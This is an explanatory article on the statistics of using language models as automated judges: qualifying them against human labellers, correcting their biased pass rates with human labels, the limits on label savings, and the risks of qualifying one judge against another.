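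The allowance accounts for people costing more than judges. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained labellers and 0.2 for experts. Its size can decide the result. If a judge wins 10 of 100 items against one person, loses 15 and ties on 75, its share of wins and ties is 0.85 and the person's is 0.90. The judge succeeds with an allowance of 0.2 (*p* = 0.002) but not with 0.1 (*p* = 0.16). A judge can therefore succeed despite being somewhat worse than the person, and the allowance is largest for experts, who are often hired because mistakes on the task are serious.

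Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets and six models of the GPT-4o generation, two of which couldn't process images. The table shows how many models passed with basic instructions.

| Dataset | Task | Labellers | Allowance | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAX | How two words are related | 8 crowd workers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| LGBTeen | Emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
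| MT-Bench | Which of two conversations is better | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Framing | How articles present climate change | 4 trained | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | Sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| SummEval | Quality of news summaries | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| 10K Prompts | Quality of prompts | 13 trained | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S | Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
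| Lesion | Features of skin lesions in images | 6 trained | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram | Describing abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |

When Calderon and colleagues added four worked examples to the instructions, two models passed on SummEval, so MT-Bench was the only dataset on which no model ever passed. Results also varied within datasets. On the skin lesions, all the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders, so an overall pass could hide a weakness on the features a doctor cares about.

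Like the agreement rate, the basic version of the test can favour a judge that never catches a bad output. Suppose 5% of outputs are bad and each of three labellers mislabels 5% of the items at random. A judge that labels every output good is also wrong on 5% of the items. On 100 items, it wins about four comparisons against each person and loses about four, so it will usually pass the test even with the smallest allowance. Something similar may have happened on SummEval, where Mistral-v3 had the highest average share of wins and ties of the six models, although its scores correlated at only 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues attribute such results partly to unbalanced labels and offer a modified test for that case.

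A newer test from an overlapping team largely avoids this problem. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, draw three human labels for each item and calculate the labellers' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for chance. They then replace one of the three labels with the judge's and calculate alpha again. They repeat this on many random resamples of the items, and the judge passes if, in at least 95% of them,

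alpha with the judge − alpha without it + 0.1 × (1 − alpha without it) > 0

The judge may increase disagreement by no more than 10%. In the example with 5% bad outputs, the always-pass judge would reduce alpha from about 0.45 to 0.20, but the rule permits a drop of only about 0.055. The test also works when different people label different items, as often happens with crowd workers.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 20 datasets. With their default instructions, the judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairs. On one dataset of images with known correct labels, nine combinations of model and instructions were at least as accurate as the average person. Eight of them passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

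Omar and colleagues also counted a judge as passing if any of up to five prompting methods succeeded, which raised the number of passes from 71 to 95. Some of the extra passes probably came from better instructions, and some may be luck from having several attempts.

Both tests depend on the labellers chosen for comparison. If they are careless, a mediocre judge can look like a good replacement. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using their test only when alpha among the labellers is at least 0.2. Even then, the customer-service company can't tell from a pass how many bad answers the judge would let through. If its labellers would miss half of the bad answers, a judge that also misses half could pass.

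### Testing whether a model meets a standard

Sometimes the evaluator cares about the judge only as a means of testing another model. Feng and colleagues consider an evaluator who wants to certify that a model's failure rate is below some limit, using a small set of human labels and a much larger set of outputs that only the judge has graded. The judge doesn't have to be as good as a person, provided it marks bad outputs as failures more often than good ones and the evaluator allows for its errors.

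The null hypothesis is that the true failure rate is at or above the limit, *t*. The evaluator certifies the model only if the evidence is strong enough to reject this. If the failure rate were exactly *t*, the judge would be expected to fail the following share of outputs:

*F* = (1 − sensitivity) × (1 − *t*) + specificity × *t*

The evaluator estimates both rates from the human labels, calculates *F*, and subtracts a safety margin. For a 5% risk of wrongly certifying a model, with *N* outputs graded only by the judge, the margin is

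1.645 × √[*F*(1 − *F*)/*N* + *t*² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/*n*<sub>bad</sub> + (1 − *t*)² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/*n*<sub>good</sub>]

The first term under the root is the sampling error in the large set. The other two account for uncertainty about the judge's specificity and sensitivity, where *n*<sub>bad</sub> and *n*<sub>good</sub> are the numbers of bad and good outputs in the human-labelled set. The evaluator certifies the model if the share of the large set that the judge fails is below *F* minus the margin.

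Suppose the limit is 20% and Judge A grades 10,000 outputs. *F* is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.22, and the margin is 0.043, so Judge A must fail fewer than 17.7% of the outputs for the model to be certified. Since Judge A wrongly fails some good outputs, that corresponds to a true failure rate of about 13%. A model with a true failure rate of 16% meets the standard but probably won't be certified.

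Nearly all of this margin comes from having only 200 human labels. If the evaluator knew Judge A's error rates exactly, the cut-off would be 21.3%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 19%. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "oracle gap". More human labels would reduce it, but having the judge grade another million outputs would barely change it.

The evaluator could also use only human labels. The model would then be certified if people failed fewer than about 15% of 200 randomly chosen outputs, an easier target than the 13% needed with Judge A. Feng and colleagues derive a general condition for when the judge helps. Judge A doesn't meet this condition for a model with a true failure rate of 15%, so human labels alone are more likely to certify the model. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 would meet it easily. An evaluator can check the condition before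 paying for thousands of automated verdicts.

Feng and colleagues prove that the risk of wrongly certifying a model is at most the chosen 5% plus an error term that shrinks as the numbers of human labels and judged outputs grow. The guarantee is therefore only approximate for small sets, and they warn that it may be imprecise when failures are rare. It also assumes that the human labels are correct and that the judge's error rates are the same in both sets of outputs.

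In experiments on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method kept wrong certifications to about 5%. It often certified more of the models that should have passed than human labels alone did, particularly with a good judge. Prediction-powered inference, another way of combining human and automated labels, usually did better still, but it reveals less about what kind of mistakes the judge makes.

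## Correcting a qualified judge's scores with human labels

A judge can pass its qualification test and still give the wrong pass rate, because its remaining errors shift that rate unless the wrong passes and wrong fails happen to cancel. Judge A, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, passes 84% of outputs when 90% are good.

Collecting more verdicts doesn't remove this bias. If Judge A grades 10,000 outputs of which 90% are good, the usual 95% interval runs from about 83% to 85%, which is narrow but excludes the true rate. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with the same error rates at 21 true pass rates between 0% and 100%, running each simulation 10,000 times with 1,000 outputs. Except at a few pass rates, intervals based on the raw rate almost never contained the true rate. Human labels can remove the bias, but the corrected figure has a wider interval.

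### Working backwards from the raw pass rate

Rogan and Gladen published the classic correction in 1978, for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. It rearranges the earlier formula for the share of outputs that a judge passes, here called the raw rate. With *g* as the true pass rate, that formula can be written as

raw rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × *g*

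and solving for *g* gives the correction:

*g* = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If Judge A passes 72% of a model's outputs, the corrected rate is (0.72 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.70. The numerator subtracts the 30% that Judge A would pass even if every output were bad. The denominator is Judge A's discrimination. Judge A shrinks real differences to 0.60 of their size, and dividing by 0.60 restores them.

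Judge A's expected raw rate always lies between 30% and 90%, so a raw rate of 28% would give a corrected rate of −3%. Sampling error can push the raw rate slightly outside this range, and Lee and colleagues cut the interval off at 0 or 1. A raw rate far outside the range would suggest that the judge's error rates on these outputs differ from those on the seed set.

The correction relies on three estimates, and discrimination magnifies the error in each. At a true pass rate of 70%, overestimating the raw rate by one point raises Judge A's corrected rate by 1/0.6, or 1.7 points. Overestimating specificity by one point raises it by 0.3/0.6, or 0.5 points, and overestimating sensitivity by one point lowers it by 0.7/0.6, or 1.2 points. Squaring these multipliers, applying them to the variance of each estimate and adding the results gives

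variance ≈ [raw rate × (1 − raw rate)/*N* + (1 − *g*)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/*n*<sub>bad</sub> + *g*² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/*n*<sub>good</sub>] / discrimination²

Here *N* is the number of outputs that only the judge graded, and *n*<sub>bad</sub> and *n*<sub>good</sub> count the bad and good outputs in the seed set. With unlimited verdicts the first term disappears. For Judge A and its seed set of 100 good and 100 bad outputs, this leaves

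(0.3² × 0.21/100 + 0.7² × 0.09/100) / 0.6² = 0.00175

The square root is 0.042, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±8.2 points. With a discrimination of 0.30 and the same numerator, the interval would be ±16.4 points.

Choosing how many good and bad outputs to label can narrow the interval. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each first, then using the judge's rough error rates to divide the remaining labels. For Judge A at a true pass rate of 70%, the best split is about 80 bad outputs and 120 good ones, which gives almost the same interval as an even split. At a true pass rate of 10%, moving from an even split to 150 bad and 50 good would narrow the interval from ±13.5 points to ±11.

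Lee and colleagues also tried the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, estimated its error rates from a tenth of the human votes, and corrected the win rates of six models. The correction removed most of the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the win rate from human votes 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to tell apart two models of similar quality.

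### Starting from the human labels instead

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses human labels only to learn the judge's error rates. If the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs to be graded, they also show the pass rate directly. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, uses both kinds of information. Counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0,

estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled outputs + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the labelled ones

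In a typical random sample of 200 outputs from the model above, people would pass 140 and Judge A would pass 144. The human pass rate minus the judge's is −2 points, so the corrected estimate is 72% − 2% = 70%. This estimate is unbiased because the expected difference in the sample equals the true pass rate minus Judge A's raw pass rate.

The variance of this estimate is

variance = Var(judge's verdict)/*N* + Var(human label − judge's verdict)/*n*

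where *n* is the number of labelled outputs. Judge A and people disagree on 16% of the outputs, so the second variance is 0.16 − 0.02², or about 0.16. With 200 labels and unlimited verdicts, the interval is ±5.5 points.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) describes a refined version of the formula above that multiplies each of the judge's verdicts by a weight. A weight of 0 removes the verdicts from the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. With unlimited verdicts, the best weight is the covariance between human labels and verdicts, divided by the variance of the verdicts. For Judge A this is 0.126 / 0.2016 = 0.625.

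The weight is the difference between the share of good outputs among those Judge A passes (87.5%) and the share among those it fails (25%), which is 0.625. Suppose people pass 73% of the 200 sampled outputs and Judge A passes 75% of them, but Judge A passes only 72% of all outputs. The sample is probably slightly better than the rest, so the evaluator subtracts 0.625 times the 3-point gap, or 1.9 points, from the human figure and reports 71.1%.

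With the best weight and unlimited verdicts, the variance becomes

variance = (1 − *r*²) × *g*(1 − *g*)/*n*

where *r* is the correlation between human labels and the judge's verdicts. Judge A's squared correlation is 0.375, which gives an interval of ±5.0 points.

### Why the intervals differ

| Method | 200 human labels | 95% interval around 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 100 good, 100 bad | ±8.2 points |
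| Human labels alone | Random sample | ±6.4 points |
| Prediction-powered, weight 1 | Random sample | ±5.5 points |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | Random sample | ±5.0 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction gives a wider interval than ignoring the judge. In a balanced seed set, the evaluator chooses the share of good outputs, so that share provides no information about the evaluated model's pass rate. The correction must estimate the pass rate entirely from the judge's scores, and dividing by the judge's discrimination magnifies any error in its measured rates. A random sample with 140 good and 60 bad outputs wouldn't help, because the formula still wouldn't use the share of good outputs, and the interval would be ±8.2 points.

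Prediction-powered inference starts with the estimate from human labels and uses the judge's scores to remove some of the random error that comes from labelling only a sample of outputs. If the judge's scores are given the best weight, the result can't be less precise than the estimate from human labels alone, apart from a small error in estimating that weight.

However, it needs that random sample. On Judge A's balanced seed set, people passed 50% and Judge A passed 60%, so the formula with a weight of 1 would subtract ten points from the raw 72% and give 62%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 70% with the same labels. It requires only that the judge's error rates are the same on the seed set and on the new outputs. If those error rates also hold for another model, the evaluator can correct that model's pass rate without any new labels.

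The correction can also give a more precise estimate than human labels alone if the judge is good enough. Lee and colleagues show that, with many labels and equal sensitivity and specificity, both rates must be at least 0.854 for this to happen. When both are 0.90, the correction is more precise if the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%. Judge A is not good enough at any pass rate. Seven recent judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons also fell short, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for the judge.

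### The factor-of-two limit

Judge A's squared correlation of 0.375 makes 200 labels as useful as 320, a gain of 1.6. Dorner and colleagues show that no cleverer unbiased method could do better under the same conditions. The largest possible gain is

gain = 1 / (1 − *r*²)

Even this requires unlimited verdicts, although a modest number provides most of the benefit. With only 1,000 unlabelled outputs, Judge A's interval would be ±5.3 points.

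Dorner and colleagues' proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, the smallest variance an unbiased estimator can have. They calculated the bound for this problem and found that it equals the variance of prediction-powered inference with the best weight. They assume pass/fail verdicts, randomly chosen labels, and a method that uses only the verdicts and labels, not the outputs themselves. They also assume that the evaluator has to learn the judge's error rates from the labels.

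The gain is at most two if the judge's agreement rate is between 50% and the evaluated model's true pass rate, which means the judge agrees with people no more often than a judge that passes every answer. Dorner and colleagues use this condition to describe evaluation at the frontier, where a new model may be better than the judge, for tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

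One version of the proof runs as follows:

1. Replace each verdict with the probability that the output is good given that verdict (0.875 and 0.25 for Judge A).
2. The squared correlation is then 1 minus the mean squared error of these probabilities, divided by *g*(1 − *g*).
3. If an output has probability *p* of being good, its expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*). The expected probability placed on the wrong label is 2*p*(1 − *p*). The mean squared error is therefore half the average probability placed on the wrong label.
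4. If the judge's agreement rate is no higher than *g*, that average probability is at least 1 − *g*. Dorner and colleagues prove this step separately.
5. The squared correlation is therefore at most 1 − 1/(2*g*). Since *g* can't exceed 1, this is at most one half.

The last line also implies a tighter limit of 2*g*. For a model with a true pass rate of 80%, a judge that meets the condition can't multiply the value of the labels by more than 1.6. Real judges may fall well short of the limit, as Judge A does:

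| Share of good outputs | Judge A's agreement rate | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 1.60 |
| 70% | 84% | 1.60 |
| 90% | 88% | 1.32 |
| 98% | 90% | 1.08 |

Judge A agrees with people more often as the evaluated model improves, but saves fewer labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can have any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100% and still save no labels. Discrimination is more informative because the squared correlation can't exceed discrimination or fall below 4*g*(1 − *g*) × discrimination². For Judge A at a pass rate *g* of 70%, those limits are 0.60 and 0.30, so the gain must lie between 1.4 and 2.5.

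Dorner and colleagues measured the gains in practice on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, using one model's answers as the answer key for another. The judges were GPT-4, a Claude Sonnet model and Llama 3 70B. The best possible gain was below two, and often far below, except when the judges marked the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was also below two, though sometimes close to it, when GPT-4 compared chatbot answers from six models on MT-Bench.

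These models are old, but the limit doesn't depend on the models used. Better judges help only if they are more accurate than the models they grade. Letting the judge express uncertainty helped a little. When Llama 3.1 405B gave a probability for each MMLU answer instead of choosing one, the gain rose but stayed below two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the stronger model.

### How an accurate judge can reverse a ranking

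If a judge has the same error rates for every model and is more likely to pass a good answer than a bad one, a better model gets a higher raw pass rate, so an evaluator who only wants to rank models may not need the correction. But Dorner and colleagues show that even an accurate judge can rank models in exactly the wrong order when its mistakes overlap with the models' own mistakes.

Suppose a judge marks other models' answers to 100 yes/no questions by comparing them with its own. The judge answers 84 correctly. Two models also get those 84 right, as well as some of the other 16.

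| | Correct answers | Answers that match the judge's |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 84 + 4 = 88 | 84 + 12 = 96 |
| Stronger model | 84 + 10 = 94 | 84 + 6 = 90 |

The judge penalises the stronger model for each answer that corrects one of the judge's mistakes. Its verdicts are right 84% of the time for both models, but it passes every wrong answer because it made the same mistake. Its specificity is therefore zero and its discrimination is slightly negative.

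To illustrate this on MMLU, Dorner and colleagues created two fictional models by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers, raising its score by 5 points in one and 10 in the other. When they used GPT-4's answers, which were 84% accurate, as the key, both improved versions ranked below the original. They also ranked the ten models that led an MMLU leaderboard in July 2024. Using Llama 3 70B as the judge, with 79% accuracy, shuffled the order heavily but didn't fully reverse it. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random kept the order almost intact. The overlap between the judge's mistakes and the models' therefore distorted the rankings more than the number of mistakes did.

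If an evaluator knows only that a judge agrees with people on 90% of each model's outputs, the raw pass rate could be up to ten points too high for one model and up to ten points too low for another. The judge is guaranteed to rank the two models correctly only if their true pass rates differ by more than 20 points. Most judges will do better than this worst case, but competing models often differ by only a few points.

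Prediction-powered inference removes the bias that causes the reversal, provided people label some of each model's outputs. But it saves few labels here. For yes/no questions where the evaluated model is right whenever the judge is right, it reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 1.125.

### When larger savings are possible

Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than doing the task. For example, an evaluator might have a judge check a chatbot's answer against a document the chatbot couldn't see. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit on label savings rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. With a tenth as many mistakes, it rises to a factor of 20. Strong judges can also save many labels when evaluating the small, cheap models that companies often choose to cut costs.

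Dividing the outputs into groups and sampling each group separately is less promising. A judge that is weaker overall may be stronger on some topics, but when Claude judged GPT-4, the possible gain exceeded a factor of two in only 6 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

An evaluator could also combine several judges' verdicts, and the combined verdict may correlate better with human labels than any single judge's. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, asked whether human labels are better used to pick the most accurate judges or to learn how far to trust each judge on a large panel. A judge that picks the better of two answers 30% of the time is as informative as one that picks it 70% of the time, because the evaluator can reverse its choices. If the evaluator knew exactly how the judges behave, adding another judge could never make the best possible prediction worse. With few labels, though, a weak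 judge's reliability is hard to estimate.

Li tested this on four benchmarks of answer pairs, with panels of 38 to 174 judges. Li used half of the correct answers to weight the judges and then to calibrate the combined probability, so that predictions given a 70% chance are right about 70% of the time. Before calibration, the top five judges did better than the whole panel. On JudgeBench, for example, they chose the better answer 79% of the time, compared with 74% for all 38. After calibration, the whole panel gave better probabilities than the top five on all four benchmarks. The difference was clearest on RewardBench 2, where the log loss, a penalty for placing probability on the wrong answer, was 0.006 for the whole panel and 0.013 for the top five.

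These losses look too low. Each pair on which the wrong answer gets at least half of the probability adds at least 0.69 to the total loss before averaging. The reported loss of 0.016 on JudgeBench therefore means the calibrated panel chose the wrong answer on at most 2.3% of pairs, down from 26% before calibration. Calibration only adjusts a single combined probability with a simple curve, so it shouldn't improve accuracy this much. The argument for keeping weak judges may be right, but the size of Li's advantage needs independent confirmation.

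### Judges that rank better than they score

In these examples, Judge A's raw pass rate is within a few points of the truth at high pass rates. Real judges can be much further off. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared judges with US workers who had rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. The workers used a nine-point scale on which 7 or more meant the answer was acceptable without edits. The paper tested 33 combinations of model and set-up on 4,501 of these ratings.

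Workers accepted 61.1% of the answers. The judges' acceptance rates ranged from 3.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 97.9% for Llama 3.3 70B, with a median of 43.9%. All 33 judges ordered pairs of answers better than chance. When the worker had given the two answers in a pair different scores, 25 judges agreed with the worker's ordering at least 60% of the time, counting a judge's ties as half. The best judge reached 66%, which is modest, since a simple statistical model trained on the words in the answers reached 64%.

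Choosing the judge with the best ordering was a poor way to estimate the acceptance rate. When Lyu and Thompson repeatedly chose a judge on half of the tasks and tested it on the other half, choosing by ordering gave an average error of 10.5 percentage points, compared with 5.8 when they chose by the acceptance rate itself. A judge could also match the workers' average score and still give a poor estimate of the acceptance rate. GPT-OSS-120B's average was only 0.12 points above the workers' on the nine-point scale, but it bunched its scores near the pass mark and accepted 78% of answers.

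The Rogan–Gladen correction couldn't usefully correct the most extreme judges' scores. Even if the worker had also accepted every answer that Opus 4.7 accepted, Opus would have accepted only 3.0 of every 61.1 good answers, so its sensitivity and discrimination would be at most 0.05. The correction divides by discrimination, so it would magnify every error at least twentyfold. Lowering the pass mark might help Opus, which still distinguishes between answers despite its low scores, but it would do little for Llama, which gave nearly every answer the same score.

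Lyu and Thompson also used worker ratings to convert the judges' scores into predictions. When they calibrated the scores to predict the average rating and then applied the pass mark of 7, the median error in the acceptance rate was still 10.7 points, because calibrated scores cluster around the average and too few reach the pass mark. Calibrating the scores to predict the probability of acceptance reduced the error to at most 0.1 points. A constant equal to the acceptance rate in the calibration ratings also reduced it to at most 0.1 points without using a judge, so the correct average came almost entirely from the human labels.

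The judges therefore saved few labels. The best calibrated scores explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings, so by the formula above, 100 labels combined with those scores are worth about 109 labels alone. In Lyu and Thompson's trials, prediction-powered estimates were sometimes slightly more and sometimes slightly less precise than human ratings alone. Each answer had only one rating, and workers may disagree widely about the same answer, so the low figure doesn't show that the judges were poor at recognising quality. But an evaluator who wants the average rating from workers like these would still need nearly as many ratings as without a judge.

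### Ranking a new model before people have compared it

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, found a similar limit for rankings. Their method, ANCHOR, estimates where people would rank a new model that only automated judges have compared with older models.

ANCHOR gives every model a score. The chance that people prefer one model's answer to another's depends on the difference between the two scores, *d*:

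chance = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*d*</sup>)

A judge's preferences follow the same formula, but with *d* replaced by *c* × *d* + *b*. Here *c* measures how strongly the judge responds to a difference that people see, and *b* is its bias towards features such as longer answers. The basic calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the older models' scores from human comparisons.
2. Estimate each judge's *c* and *b* from its comparisons of the same older models.
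3. Find the score for the new model that best explains the judges' comparisons of it with the older ones.

A further correction allows for the errors that the first two steps pass on to the third.

Suppose an unbiased judge prefers the new model to an older one 62% of the time. The formula gives this rate if the score difference is 0.5 and *c* is 1, but also if the difference is 1 and *c* is 0.5. People would prefer the new model 62% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second. Doubling every score difference and halving *c* leaves all the judge's preference rates unchanged, so only human comparisons can determine the scale, however many comparisons the judge makes.

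The variance of the new model's score therefore has one part that shrinks with the number of human comparisons and another that shrinks with the number of judge comparisons. Zhou and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 human comparisons while increasing the judge comparisons from 1,000 to 16,000. The judges' part of the variance fell substantially, but the human part hardly changed. When two models are equally good, however, more judge comparisons keep improving the estimate of the difference between them, because a difference of zero stays zero on any scale.

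Zhou and colleagues then tested ANCHOR on Chatbot Arena data with 20 models, treating each in turn as new and hiding its human comparisons. ANCHOR's scores had a typical error of 0.18, compared with 0.29 when human and judge comparisons were pooled. For two evenly matched models, an error of 0.18 would change the predicted chance of winning by about 4.5 percentage points. ANCHOR's rankings differed from the human ranking by an average of 0.55 places per model, and the next best method's differed by 0.85.

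But its 95% intervals contained the human score for only 14 of the 20 models. Some misses may have occurred because the human scores were themselves estimates, with errors that the intervals didn't account for, and others because the judges had preferences that the recorded features missed. In a further simulation, Zhou and colleagues found that an unrecorded preference for longer answers could move a new model to the wrong rank. They suggest that some human comparisons of the new model could limit this error.

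## Using one qualified judge to qualify the next

An evaluator who has qualified one judge will often want another, because the provider may withdraw the old judge's model or release a cheaper one that might do the same work. Human labels are slow to collect, whereas the old judge can label thousands of outputs in an afternoon, so it is tempting to test the new judge against the old one's verdicts.

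### How a chain of judges works

1. People label the seed set.
2. The evaluator tests the old judge on the sealed part of the seed set and qualifies it.
3. The old judge labels a much larger set, of perhaps 10,000 outputs.
4. The evaluator tests the new judge against those 10,000 verdicts.
5. If the new judge qualifies, it can label outputs for testing a third judge, and so on.

A chain of judges is cheap and fast, and it can cover rare kinds of output that a seed set of 200 would miss. It also works on outputs that people aren't allowed to read, such as private documents. If the evaluator has saved the old judge's verdicts, they remain available after the provider withdraws the model.

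The alternative is direct qualification, in which the evaluator tests every judge against human labels. This is often cheaper than it might seem because the evaluator can reuse the same labels. For *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), researchers labelled how faithful models' outputs were to their input data. They used 540 labelled outputs to tune the judge's instructions and held out another 108, then tested five judges on both sets. Claude Opus 5 agreed most closely with the human labels but cost too much to run on the whole collection, so the researchers chose Kimi K3. They didn't need to test Kimi against Opus because they could test both against the human labels.

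For most replacements, the evaluator already has a set of human labels and only needs to run the new judge on it, although reusing sealed labels gives later judges more chances to pass by luck.

Sometimes the goal is for the new judge to agree with the old one. A company that has tracked its chatbot's pass rate for two years may want a replacement that gives the same verdicts, including the mistakes, so that the pass rate doesn't jump when the judge changes. Using the old judge to qualify the new one tests this well. The difficulty arises when the evaluator wants to know how well the new judge agrees with people.

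### How errors accumulate

Suppose that the old judge disagrees with people on 10% of outputs, and the new judge disagrees with the old one on 10% of the same outputs. If both disagreements fall on the same output, they cancel, because there are only two possible verdicts. The new judge has then corrected the old judge's mistake. This gives

new judge's disagreement with people = 10% + 10% − 2 × overlap

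where the overlap is the share of outputs on which both disagreements occur. It can be anything from 0 to 10%, so the new judge disagrees with people on anything from 0 to 20% of outputs.

| Where the new judge departs from the old one | Overlap | Its disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Only where the old judge was wrong | 10% | 0% |
| At random | 1% | 18% |
| Only where the old judge was right | 0% | 20% |

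If the two measured disagreement rates are *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub>, the new judge's disagreement with people lies between |*e*<sub>1</sub> − *e*<sub>2</sub>| and *e*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub>. The upper limit grows with every link, so after four links of 10% each, the last judge could disagree with people on 40% of outputs.

The rates are also estimates. If the old judge was right on 90% of 200 human-labelled outputs, its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 85%. The new judge could then disagree with people on as many as 25% of outputs. More verdicts from the old judge wouldn't reduce that uncertainty.

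An evaluator who wants a single figure has to assume something about where the disagreements fall. One common assumption is that each verdict depends on the true quality of the output only through the previous judge's verdict. Suppose that the new judge passes a share *p* of the outputs that the old judge passed, and a share *q* of those that it failed. Then, using the old judge's sensitivity and specificity,

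new judge's pass rate on good outputs = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − sensitivity) × *q*

new judge's pass rate on bad outputs = (1 − specificity) × *p* + specificity × *q*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the new judge's discrimination:

(sensitivity + specificity − 1) × (*p* − *q*)

The first bracket is the old judge's discrimination, measured against human labels, and *p* − *q* is the new judge's discrimination, measured against the old judge. Under this assumption, discriminations multiply along the chain. Three links with a discrimination of 0.8 each give 0.8³, or 0.51, overall. If each judge makes both kinds of error equally often, a discrimination of 0.8 means 90% accuracy and 0.51 means 76%.

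The assumption would hold exactly if the new judge never saw the outputs and copied the old judge's verdicts, with occasional random slips. But real judges read the outputs themselves. The new judge's discrimination will be higher than the product if the judge recognises some of the old judge's mistakes, and lower if it repeats those mistakes and adds others of its own.

Suppose instead that the judges err independently. Any mistakes the new judge made would then create more disagreements with the old judge than they removed. An old judge with a 10% error rate would disagree with a perfect new judge on 10% of outputs, so if the observed disagreement is also 10%, the new judge must be perfect. The same test result can thus mean an error rate of 0% or 18%, and we can't tell which from the old judge's verdicts.

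### Why a better judge can get a lower score

Take an old judge that is right on 900 of 1,000 outputs, and four candidates to replace it:

| New judge | Agreement with the old judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the old judge | 100% | 90% |
| Repeats all 100 mistakes and adds 30 | 97% | 87% |
| Corrects 50 mistakes and adds none | 95% | 95% |
| Makes no mistakes | 90% | 100% |

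The perfect judge gets the lowest score and the copy gets the highest. An evaluator who required 95% agreement would reject the perfect judge and accept the one that is worse than its predecessor.

Measuring how often a new judge agrees with an old one can't show that the new judge is better, however many outputs are compared, because the agreement rate is the same whichever judge serves as the reference. If the old judge is right on 90% of outputs and the new judge agrees with it on 97%, the new judge is right on at least 87%. If they agreed on every output, the new judge would also be right on 90%.

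*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) compares this problem to the one medical researchers face when they assess a new diagnostic test against an older one that makes mistakes. The danger is greater for automated judges because related models often make the same mistakes. If an evaluator repeatedly picks the candidate that agrees best with the current judge, each new judge is likely to resemble the last one, including in its faults.

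Faults in the human labels can pass down the chain too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people may answer a question even when they have no real opinion on it. A judge can learn to reproduce those answers and score well against them, and will then repeat them across every output it labels. Asking people the same question in different words could reveal the problem, but comparing one judge with another wouldn't.

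### Asking people about the disagreements

When two pass/fail judges disagree on an output, one is right and the other is wrong. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those outputs don't affect which judge is more accurate. To find out which one is, people need to label only the disagreements.

Suppose the judges disagree on 100 of 1,000 outputs, and people who haven't seen either verdict agree with the new judge on 65 of them. The new judge is right on 30 more outputs than the old one, which makes it three percentage points more accurate (95% interval roughly 1 to 5). If people had instead labelled 100 outputs chosen at random, the judges would have disagreed on only about ten of them, too few to show which judge is more accurate.

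These labels don't show how accurate either judge is overall. If the old judge made 100 mistakes and the new judge corrected 65, they share the other 35. An evaluator who assumes that both judges are right whenever they agree would put the old judge's accuracy at 93.5% and the new one's at 96.5%. The true figures are 90% and 93%. Medical statisticians call this error discrepant analysis. The remedy is to have people also label a random sample of the agreed outputs, and to weight each group by its share of all outputs.

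In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) did this to choose a judge for answers to numerical questions about finance. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 both judged 3,000 answers and agreed on 91.6% of them. One of the researchers then labelled all 252 disagreements and 252 of the agreed answers, without seeing either judge's verdict.

After weighting, DeepSeek matched the human labels on 91.4% of answers and Claude on 90.0%. DeepSeek tended to reject answers that the person accepted, and Claude tended to accept answers that the person rejected. Ye and colleagues chose DeepSeek, partly because they preferred an overly strict judge to an overly generous one. DeepSeek's lead is small, and the labels may reflect how strict the one human labeller was.

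The published figures also suggest that both judges were wrong on about 5% of all answers, which would be more than half of DeepSeek's mistakes. Labelling only the answers the judges disagreed on would have missed all of these shared mistakes.

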